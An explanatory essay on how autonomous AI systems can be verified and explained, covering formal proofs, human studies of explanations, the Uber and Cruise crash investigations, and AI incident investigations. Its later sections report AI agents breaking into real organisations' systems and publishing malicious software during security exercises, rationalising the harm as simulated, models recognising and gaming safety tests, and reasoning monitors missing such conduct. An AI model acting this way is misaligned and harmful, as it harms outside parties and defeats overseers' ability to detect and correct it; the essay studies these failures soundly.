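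Tian and colleagues train networks that apply one simple formula in each region of the state space, which made verification up to 438 times faster than for ordinary networks. Their most complex system had 12 dimensions, while a driverless car's camera produces millions of numbers per image.

The guarantee also depends on how accurately the equations describe the environment. If a worn motor responds more slowly than the equations predict, the proof no longer applies to the real machine. The phone company has no equations for what its customers will write, but it could still verify the short program that blocks the deletion of customers with another line in use. It would prove that no combination of database entries makes the program break that rule.

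### What stronger AI provers change

Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies for one toy task, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes writing proofs by hand for each model and task as the main obstacle to handling larger ones. AI could now do much of that work. A computer can check each step, so nobody would have to read the proofs. The proof that tries every input is already too long for a person to read. Checking one of its 140 trillion operations every second would take about 4.5 million years.

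People can rely on a proof that none of them has read, as long as they trust the program that checks the steps and read the statement being proved. This helps with unattended systems, because a proof about a network could be valid even if it were far too long for any person to read. But a guarantee need not bring understanding. Gross and colleagues got their best guarantee by trying all 16.8 million inputs, which did not show how the networks find the largest number.

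However, a better prover still can't prove something false. GPT-2 changes its predictions when someone swaps in a synonym, so no proof will show that it doesn't. Proof length also still matters, because a computer has to check the proof. With 20 numbers instead of four, the largest-number task has about 10³⁶ possible inputs, too many for any computer to try, so a proof would have to use the network's structure. AI provers are subject to the same worst-case complexity results, but they might find reasons people have missed for errors to cancel. None of the studies above tried an AI prover on a trained network.

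### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The largest of four numbers has an exact definition, so Gross and colleagues could state precisely what they were proving. There is no agreed formal statement of when a phone company should delete a customer's records. Suppose the company specifies that its agent may delete records only if the account is dormant and the customer has asked to close a line. Suppose also that an AI proves the agent always complies. Anna's case met both conditions, so deleting all her records would comply with the specification, and a computer checking the proof would find no error.

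Even this flawed rule would be hard to state formally. If another language model has to judge which emails count as a request, the theorem shows only that the agent's behavior is consistent with that model's judgments.

A specification also determines which inputs count and how much. Gross and colleagues' guarantees are for average accuracy when all inputs are equally likely. Their explanation suggests that the networks copy numbers below about 7 less reliably, but all four numbers are that small in only about 1 input in 7,000, so this weakness hardly affects the average. The theorem would still be true if users mostly entered small numbers, even though they could then encounter the weakness constantly.

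The explanation exposed this weakness, just as the bracket circuit led Gao and colleagues to a failure they could then test for. Someone who understood that the phone company's agent treats a dormant account as a sign that the customer has left might have asked about people with two lines. The company could then have added that case to the specification and had a computer check it.

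## Studies of people using explanations

People still read explanations of fully autonomous systems before release and after something goes wrong, but researchers seldom check whether the explanations help. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI and found that 128 (0.7%) included any kind of human study. Their keyword search may have missed some, but even ten times as many would be only 7% of the papers.

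### Would this rule always win?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can check a robot's rules before it runs. They doubted the common claim that rules written in formal logic are easy for people to interpret. They found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, none of which had tested it on anyone except the paper's own authors.

The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and from research groups that specialise in formal logic. Thirteen counted as familiar with formal methods. In a simple grid game, blue robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red robots. Participants saw a starting position and a specification, and had to decide whether every route that obeyed the specification would win.

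The specifications used signal temporal logic, which states what must be true and when. A simple made-up example is

F[0,20](blue is at the flag) ∧ G[0,30](blue is at least 2 squares from red)

F means "at some time in this window", G means "throughout this window" and ∧ means "and". This specification is invalid because blue could reach the flag and stay there. A reader who pictures only a sensible route that ends at home would wrongly accept it.

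Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Each participant judged 30 cases as "valid", "invalid because no route can obey it" or "invalid because blue can lose", and earned money for correct answers.

On average, participants got 45% right. Random guessing would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%. Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem.

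Participants were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but when blue could lose, they were wrong much more often than right, which is the more dangerous mistake. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were very confident and about equally so whether they were right or wrong, so a company could not have used their confidence to decide which of their approvals to trust.

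In a follow-up also called *STL* for short, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help 55 new participants by making them show their work. Participants had to draw three winning routes that obeyed a specification to call it valid, or one losing route that did to call it invalid. One group also got feedback on whether its routes obeyed the specification, and a control group drew no routes.

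| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier 45%.

Three winning routes don't prove that a specification is valid, because another route could obey it and still lose. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly accepted it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who rejected it. This suggests that those who accepted it could apply the rule but had not thought of a losing route that obeyed it.

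Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for such exceptions and show them to the reader. An exception to the phone company's deletion rule would be a customer with a second line in use.

### Visible models and overlooked mistakes

People seem to find simple numerical models easier to judge than logic. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used two or eight inputs, and participants either saw its formula or did not. The predictions were identical for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the model was presented.

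People who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's output, as advocates of simple models would expect. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than other participants did, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The model also valued each bathroom at $350,000, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't. In the first two experiments, the two groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the model for a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms.

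The likely reason is information overload. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the odd combination of rooms almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. In the third, people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, and those who later saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. Both changes drew attention to the apartment. An investigator could likewise study Anna's account before reading any explanation of why the agent deleted her records.

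### Right and wrong advice

An investigator who receives an AI-written explanation has to decide whether to accept it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied a similar decision with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. An AI that was about as accurate as the participants recommended an answer and showed its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

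When judging beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with highlights supporting the AI's answer. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the losses from bad advice cancelled out the gains from good advice. Explanations written by an expert did no better.

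One exception was book reviews, where explanations improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were obvious even without explanations. So explanations don't always increase over-reliance, but they may protect people least when the error is hard to see.

Bansal and colleagues also noticed a problem with earlier studies that reported benefits. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87%. Explanations can look useful in such a study just because they lead people to defer to a more accurate AI. People don't have the same reason to defer to an AI interpreter until someone has established that its explanations are usually right.

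### Checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

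In the second study, participants judged finished tasks using one of three summaries:

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. The log entry "Records removed at customer's request" could reassure a reader in the same way.

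The third study compared giving participants both the list and the agent's full record with giving them the record alone. Accuracy was 77% with the list (37 of 48 judgements) and 73% without it (35 of 48). The study had too few people to rule out either a useful benefit or a harmful effect. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with the list and 271 without it, but this difference is also uncertain. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the list, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 without it.

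The interface may have caused some of that false confidence. It showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent itself had recorded as met, even if that record was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that summaries of an agent's steps can create an "illusion of accountability".

Outside experiments, people may check even less. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 software developers described spot-checking their agents instead of reviewing everything. It also cites a study of four engineers whose attention declined as a task went on.

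### Can readers find the real reason?

None of these experiments asked people to distinguish a faithful explanation from a false one. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) came closer by testing whether people can tell which parts of a model's written reasoning affected what it wrote next. The researchers removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later one. If the new sentence differed in meaning, the removed sentence had affected it.

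Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question offered four candidate sentences, exactly one of which had mattered. Participants averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Education, experience with AI and time spent made no significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

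Participants scored 38% on text from DeepSeek-R1 but only 21% on text from Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing. Their intuitions about how reasoning works seem to have misled them on the Qwen text.

The test is somewhat unfair to readers, however. In one example about a runner, the sentence that led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters" was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without it, the model began planning its next step instead of stating the distance. A reader who chose the sentence containing the distance would have been wrong about what caused the wording, but perhaps right about where the fact came from. The models solved all the maths problems correctly, and the experiment didn't measure which sentences affected their final answers. It shows that people can't tell from the text alone which sentences caused others, though they may still understand other important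 things in it.

*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes an experiment with deliberately false explanations of self-driving cars' actions. Participants watched driving videos and rated explanations that were accurate, gave the right action but the wrong reason, or got both wrong. Such ratings can measure how errors affect passengers' attitudes, but testing passengers' judgement would require asking them which explanations were false. Passengers can easily spot a misstated action by watching the road, but a wrong reason, such as braking for a pedestrian when the car actually reacted to a shadow, may fit everything they can see.

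### Short tasks, lay readers and simple models

Most of these participants had about an hour or less and no experience of the task, whereas a crash investigator has months, colleagues and professional training. More time within a single session did not help Hurley's participants or Levy's. But Hurley and colleagues note that the teaching method they borrowed usually shows its benefits over a semester. They also suggest testing lawyers and forensic accountants, who are trained to look for people who obey a rule but defeat its purpose.

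The results are probably too optimistic because the systems were so simple. A person who can't check a robot on a small grid is unlikely to do better with a specification for city traffic. In many of the experiments, half the cases were also wrong, so participants saw errors far more often than they would with a reliable system, where long runs of correct results could make them less careful.

Real investigators can do more than read, though. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants repeated the agent's task themselves in a browser, which may have masked differences between the two interfaces. None of these experiments gave people descriptions of a network's activations, so they are only indirect evidence of how well investigators would use such descriptions.

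### Explanations for AI readers

If people read explanations badly, an AI could read them instead. This is clearly a good idea for some tasks, such as those in Siu's experiment, where every question had an objectively correct answer and software can search for a losing route more thoroughly than a person can. But as with proofs, somebody still has to specify the right goal.

In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) went further by designing models for AI readers. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote programs that make numerical predictions from tables of data, to improve their accuracy and readability. The researchers measured readability by how many questions a language model could answer from the program's printed description alone. Typically, the language model had to work out what the program would predict for given inputs, or which input would produce a given output.

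One of the resulting models, HingeEBM, predicted almost as well as the best existing model in the comparison. The language model answered 71% of new questions about HingeEBM correctly, compared with 17% for the existing model. Singh and colleagues also gave ten of the new models to four AI data-analysis agents. The strongest agent's score rose by 8% and the weakest agent's by 73%, although another language model did the scoring.

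The method can also reward unfaithful descriptions. Some programs printed the answers to the test questions, which the researchers discovered by testing them on new questions. HingeEBM prints a simplified equation with straight lines but makes its predictions with a more complicated calculation, so an AI could understand the printed equation perfectly and still be wrong about the model. Singh and colleagues did not test whether people can read these descriptions.

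AI readers do not necessarily benefit from information about a network's internals either. In Karvonen and colleagues' trial, three tools that read activations did not help AI predictors. AI readers need the same kind of test as human readers, one that includes wrong explanations and measures how many of them the reader accepts.

Accountability is harder to delegate to an AI. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that a regulator asking why someone was refused a loan and an engineer fixing the model may need different explanations. If only an AI can read the original explanation, a court has to decide whether to believe that AI's summary. The judge is then in much the same position as the participants in Bansal and colleagues' study, who accepted wrong advice more readily when it came with reasons. The applicant's lawyer could use a second AI to read the original, but if the two AIs disagreed,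 the judge could not settle the matter by reading it.

Another difficulty is that each person who talks with an AI may receive a different explanation. Kim and colleagues recognise that people need a shared document to criticise and agree on, and propose that the AI write a report at the end of the conversation, though this wouldn't ensure that the report is faithful.

Experiments on the system are easier to share. Suppose the agent deletes Anna's records in 29 of 30 reruns that include her email and in 28 of 30 that leave it out. A judge can understand those numbers without reading an activation or a formula, and an expert for the other side can repeat the test. The AI reader's explanation would not have to serve as the evidence.

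## Evidence used after failures of deployed systems

Investigators of a failure have to start with whatever the system recorded. In two well-documented crashes of automated cars, the records included human-readable labels and rules. In several incidents with AI agents in 2026, the records were largely the agents' own written reasoning, and the developer's first conclusions from it were partly wrong.

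### Changing labels in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system controlled the car, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system computed as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour:

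| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
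| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and earlier positions. It generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever the label changed, it discarded the earlier positions, which would have shown that the woman was moving sideways. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only while the object was labelled "pedestrian", and it never gave the woman that label.

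A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would have been early enough for the car to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. From 20 metres per second, roughly the car's speed, the car would have travelled 26 metres in the 1.4 seconds needed to reach full braking, then another 16 metres before stopping. Without braking, it covered those 42 metres in 2.1 seconds, so braking could have started up to half a second after the prediction.

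The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent the collision. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software calculated that the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, so it only began to slow the car gently.

The NTSB based its account of the software on logged intermediate results and on design rules that Uber's engineers could explain, so nobody had to interpret activations. The table doesn't show why the labels kept changing, but the investigators didn't need to know that to identify the dangerous rule about discarded positions.

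Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This claim came from the company under investigation. Uber had also changed several things at once, so the comparison can't show how much any one flaw contributed.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Video from a camera inside the car showed that she had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. A fully autonomous car would have no operator to film, so investigators would depend more on the software's records.

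### A frontal collision labelled as a side impact

A human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over to the kerb.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian before the impact but then misclassified the collision as a side impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Carrier Management (2024) adds that after she fell, most of her body except her legs was out of view of the car's laser sensor, or lidar. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car also failed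 to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

Cruise explained why the label mattered in its recall notice to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. After a collision, the software either stopped the car in place or pulled it over, depending on who was involved, where the car had been hit and how severe the impact seemed. An investigator who knows this rule can see how a wrong label could set the car moving again.

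Readable records are of little use to people who don't see them. Cruise reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise then paid for both outside reviews, one by Exponent and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about those at General Motors.

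### What an end-to-end network would leave behind

Both investigations depended on software that passed named results from one stage to the next. An *end-to-end* driving network turns sensor readings into steering and braking without having to produce named results in between. If one had driven the car in Tempe, the log could have contained the camera images, the lidar data and the car's movements, but no line reading "bicycle, stationary". Engineers also couldn't have pointed to a written rule about discarding positions, even if the network had learned to do something similar.

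If the company had kept the sensor data and the exact version of the network, investigators could recompute its activations and fit a linear probe to detect pedestrians. But even if the probe detected a pedestrian four seconds before impact, they still wouldn't know why the car had failed to brake.

Investigators could learn more by replaying the recorded drive with one change, such as removing the bicycle from the images and lidar data, and checking whether the network braked. The edited data would have to be realistic enough that editing artifacts did not affect the network's response, and the test would cover only the changes investigators tried. In Tempe, by contrast, investigators could directly identify the part of the software to change from the readable record.

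Developers can train an end-to-end network to output object labels as well as steering commands. This would give investigators a similar table, but the steering might not depend on those labels. Investigators would have to check whether it does before treating a wrong label as the cause of a crash.

### Agents that left their exercise

AI agents built on language models leave a readable record because they usually write out some reasoning before each action. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described what happened when several Claude models reached the real internet by accident during exercises that asked them to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

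Three models broke into the systems of real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside machines. An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target and broke into an unrelated company's systems.

These facts came from logs of the models' commands and the replies they received. The logs mattered because the two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. But logs help only if someone finds the right ones, and a search of 141,006 test runs missed a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August and then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million that an automatic filter had flagged. The search found no other cases as serious, which is reassuring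 but depends on the accuracy of the filter and of Claude's review.

In July, Anthropic also wrote that the models had acted this way because they believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around the model). This judgement relied on the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated.

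In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The company now considered Mythos 5's reasoning biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

### Testing a stated belief

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. It showed other copies of the model individual replies from the logs and asked whether each pointed to a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning in only three cases, or about 1%.

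The size of this gap is hard to interpret. A copy shown a single realistic reply may classify it as real even when it is simulated, because good simulations imitate real systems. The copies also had to answer a direct question, while the original reasoning did not address the question in 27% of cases. But the original reasoning classified another 72% of the replies as simulated, and the direct question can't explain those cases.

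The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had decided to publish the package, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read (27% of answers) than when the question was an ordinary one (13%). An investigator who asked only once could therefore have reached very different conclusions depending on the timing and wording of the question.

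Reruns gave clearer evidence about whether Mythos 5 went ahead because it thought the internet was simulated. If it did, stronger signs of a real internet should have made it hold back. Anthropic added such signs just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, the same as without the added signs.

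However, when the investigators inserted a line explicitly stating that a host was on the public internet, the model never went ahead with its original way of publishing the package. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. So the model's view of the situation did affect its actions, but a likelihood of real harm was not enough to change them without an unmistakable statement.

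Reminders that only the listed systems were in scope also worked better when they were recent. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. This is worrying for unattended agents, which may act hours after receiving their instructions. Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

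### When stopping was partly luck

Reruns also weakened the most hopeful finding from July. The internal research model had recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack without being told to. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging and contrasted it with the older Opus 4.7, which had carried on. But when Anthropic later replayed the transcript from just before the model stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns.

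If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have an even chance of having stopped after about 120 actions. If instead most runs had little or no chance of stopping, many would never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The company's name seemed to affect the rate, which fell to zero when the investigators replaced the name with a fictitious one.

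Opus 4.7's written reasoning was more straightforward. The model correctly wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often, which at least partly supports its stated reasoning.

The main conclusions and their evidence were:

| Conclusion | Main evidence |
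|---|---|
| The models broke into real systems | logs |
| Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation (withdrawn) | written reasoning |
| Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in a biased way | written reasoning, judgements by other copies and follow-up questions |
| Signs of a real internet did not deter Mythos 5 | reruns |
| The research model might easily have continued | reruns |
| Opus 4.7 attacked a company it recognised as real | written reasoning and logs |
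| Mythos 5 may have had doubts it did not express | activations, weakly |

### What the activations added

The investigators used natural language autoencoders, which can confabulate, and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. In sentences where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the lens detected words such as "probably" or "perhaps", which did not appear in the text, at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences.

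The autoencoder's descriptions contained signs that the internet was real for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model's reasoning described it as simulated. In one case, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the description referred to a real one. The 19% figure would be more informative alongside the rate from an exercise that really was simulated, since a description might refer to a page as real simply because it looked exactly like a real page.

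Descriptions of the model's answers to follow-up questions sometimes mentioned "rationalization". They did so consistently for 103 (4%) of the 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless. Anthropic points out that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text, because the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation. For the research model, the signal appeared in 10 of the 210 answers in which it continued its task and in none of those in which it chose to stop. A signal this rare could easily be absent from a small comparison group by chance.

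Anthropic calls the activation readings inconclusive on their own. The main conclusions rest on logs, written reasoning and reruns, so they would be the same without the readings. Those other methods leave open whether the model represented doubts that it didn't write down. The activation readings address this question but have not answered it so far.

Even after this experience, Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have more practice interpreting them. But its tests show that building an automatic safeguard on them is risky. A monitor that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's new monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Anyone designing a check for the phone company's agent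 should therefore compare the agent's reasons with information the agent didn't write, such as the database entry for Anna's second line.

### Few cases, mostly self-reported

In these incidents, Anthropic built the models, ran the exercises, investigated the results and decided what to publish. It also used language models to grade many of the results and could not check all of their grades by hand. In its favour, it published the Mythos 5 transcript and corrected its own account in a way that made its models look worse. It has also signed an agreement with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, for an investigation with access to transcripts and staff.

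Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own security tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the accidental connection that Anthropic emphasised in July was not a factor. This conclusion concerns what the model did, which can be established from logs, and doesn't settle why the model did it.

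In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* added examples of unintended actions that the company had observed during evaluations and internal use of Claude. As with the earlier examples, the developer reported these.

The September assessment covered only four incidents, comprising seven runs. All seven took place in exercises built by the same outside partner, and in four of them the models attacked the same company. All the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. The incidents show that a model's stated reasons can mislead experienced investigators, but they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

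### A reply in Russian

Activation readings were more useful in a case with a narrower symptom. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to investigate why the model sometimes replied in Russian when it should not have. The autoencoders' descriptions of the model's activations led them to malformed training data.

This is probably the best example of the tools helping with a failure that nobody had planted. The descriptions only had to suggest where to look, so they did not have to be accurate in every detail. Once the researchers had found the malformed data, anyone with access could see the fault without relying on the autoencoder. To measure how much the data contributed, a developer could retrain the model without it and count the Russian replies.

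Anthropic had less success tracing the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It searched its training data and earlier models but found no single root cause. It found examples of biased reasoning in transcripts from training, but these examples did not become more common as training went on. Biased reasoning may be harder to trace than a reply in the wrong language, which is easy to recognise and may come from one batch of bad examples. The bias can appear in any task, and many parts of training could each contribute a little to it.

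If the phone company's agent had learned from a few faulty examples to delete dormant accounts, descriptions of its activations might help the company find those examples. The descriptions would be less likely to help if the agent deleted the accounts because of a general tendency to finish tasks despite doubts.

### Less reasoning in writing

Written reasoning became useful evidence partly because models needed it for long calculations. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before producing the next token. It can write down an intermediate result and read it back to continue, so a long calculation tends to leave some of its steps in the text. As models learn to do more within their layers, they can leave out more of these steps.

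AI systems are already becoming harder to monitor. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), found the same trend across leading models, and also found that models are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

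In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If so, the progress that makes models more capable also makes their written reasoning less complete, and this trend may be difficult to stop.

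The model's reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident was plentiful but biased, which is a separate problem. Reruns don't depend on what a model writes, but they become less informative if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Activation readings could in principle fill the gap, which makes their weak results to date more serious. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

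### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it was giving up its main goal of fully working out the mechanisms inside networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and his colleagues explain that they now choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on *proxy tasks*, which are tests with a clear result that stand in for the real goal.

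One reason was their experience with sparse autoencoders, which they had spent much of 2024 improving. They had measured how accurately and how sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but couldn't tell how much a better score mattered in practice. They also tested the prediction that probes built on the autoencoders' features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and found it mostly false.

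The main example given for pragmatic interpretability comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, but it was also good at recognising tests. When researchers steered its activations away from the idea of being tested, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They learned that the model's perfect score was misleading without fully explaining how it recognised tests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple technique had worked better than more complex ones.

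Some researchers dislike this direction. One commenter on the announcement argued that the most important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's work around its later uses. The objection has some merit here, because reliably explaining an unfamiliar decision might require the complete understanding that the team no longer pursues as its main goal. The team doesn't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with enough time.

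Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year, partly because of failures like those of 2026. Lindsey writes that incidents involving real people and systems have created a growing need to investigate failures forensically, find their root causes and explain them clearly to the public. He also cites the decline of written reasoning as a reason to develop monitors that read activations directly. Both laboratories now judge their tools by whether they help with such problems. The activation readings in the Mythos 5 investigation have only begun to meet that standard.

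## What laws and courts accept as an explanation

Laboratories that investigate their own models can decide what counts as good evidence, but Anna can demand only what the law entitles her to. A court may have to decide whether the phone company's answer is good enough. The most relevant rules for decisions about people are European data protection law and the EU AI Act. United Nations rules cover driverless vehicles, and a Pentagon directive covers American autonomous weapons. Some of these texts require explanations, but none requires anyone to base an explanation on a network's activations.

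### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European case also began with a phone company. A mobile operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

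The judgment in her case, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets out the history. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this did not explain the assessment, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling refused to make the company say more. When CK sued again, a court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to hand over. The expert listed four things:

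- the personal data behind each factor in the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after it scored CK. CK could have used them to check whether the rule she had been given produced the company's scores. Researchers measure the fidelity of a symbolic approximation in much the same way.

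The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court how much of this the GDPR requires. In February 2025 the EU court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company must explain this concisely and intelligibly, even if the calculation is complex.

Handing over a formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. Suppose a credit agency uses the invented formula

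score = 50 + 3 · years at current address − 9 · unpaid bills

and a contract requires a score of 56. A customer with two years at her address and one unpaid bill scores 47. Most people could work that out for themselves. But if the formula had 40 inputs and hundreds of intervals, it would be just as complete, and few customers could tell from it which of their data had counted against them.

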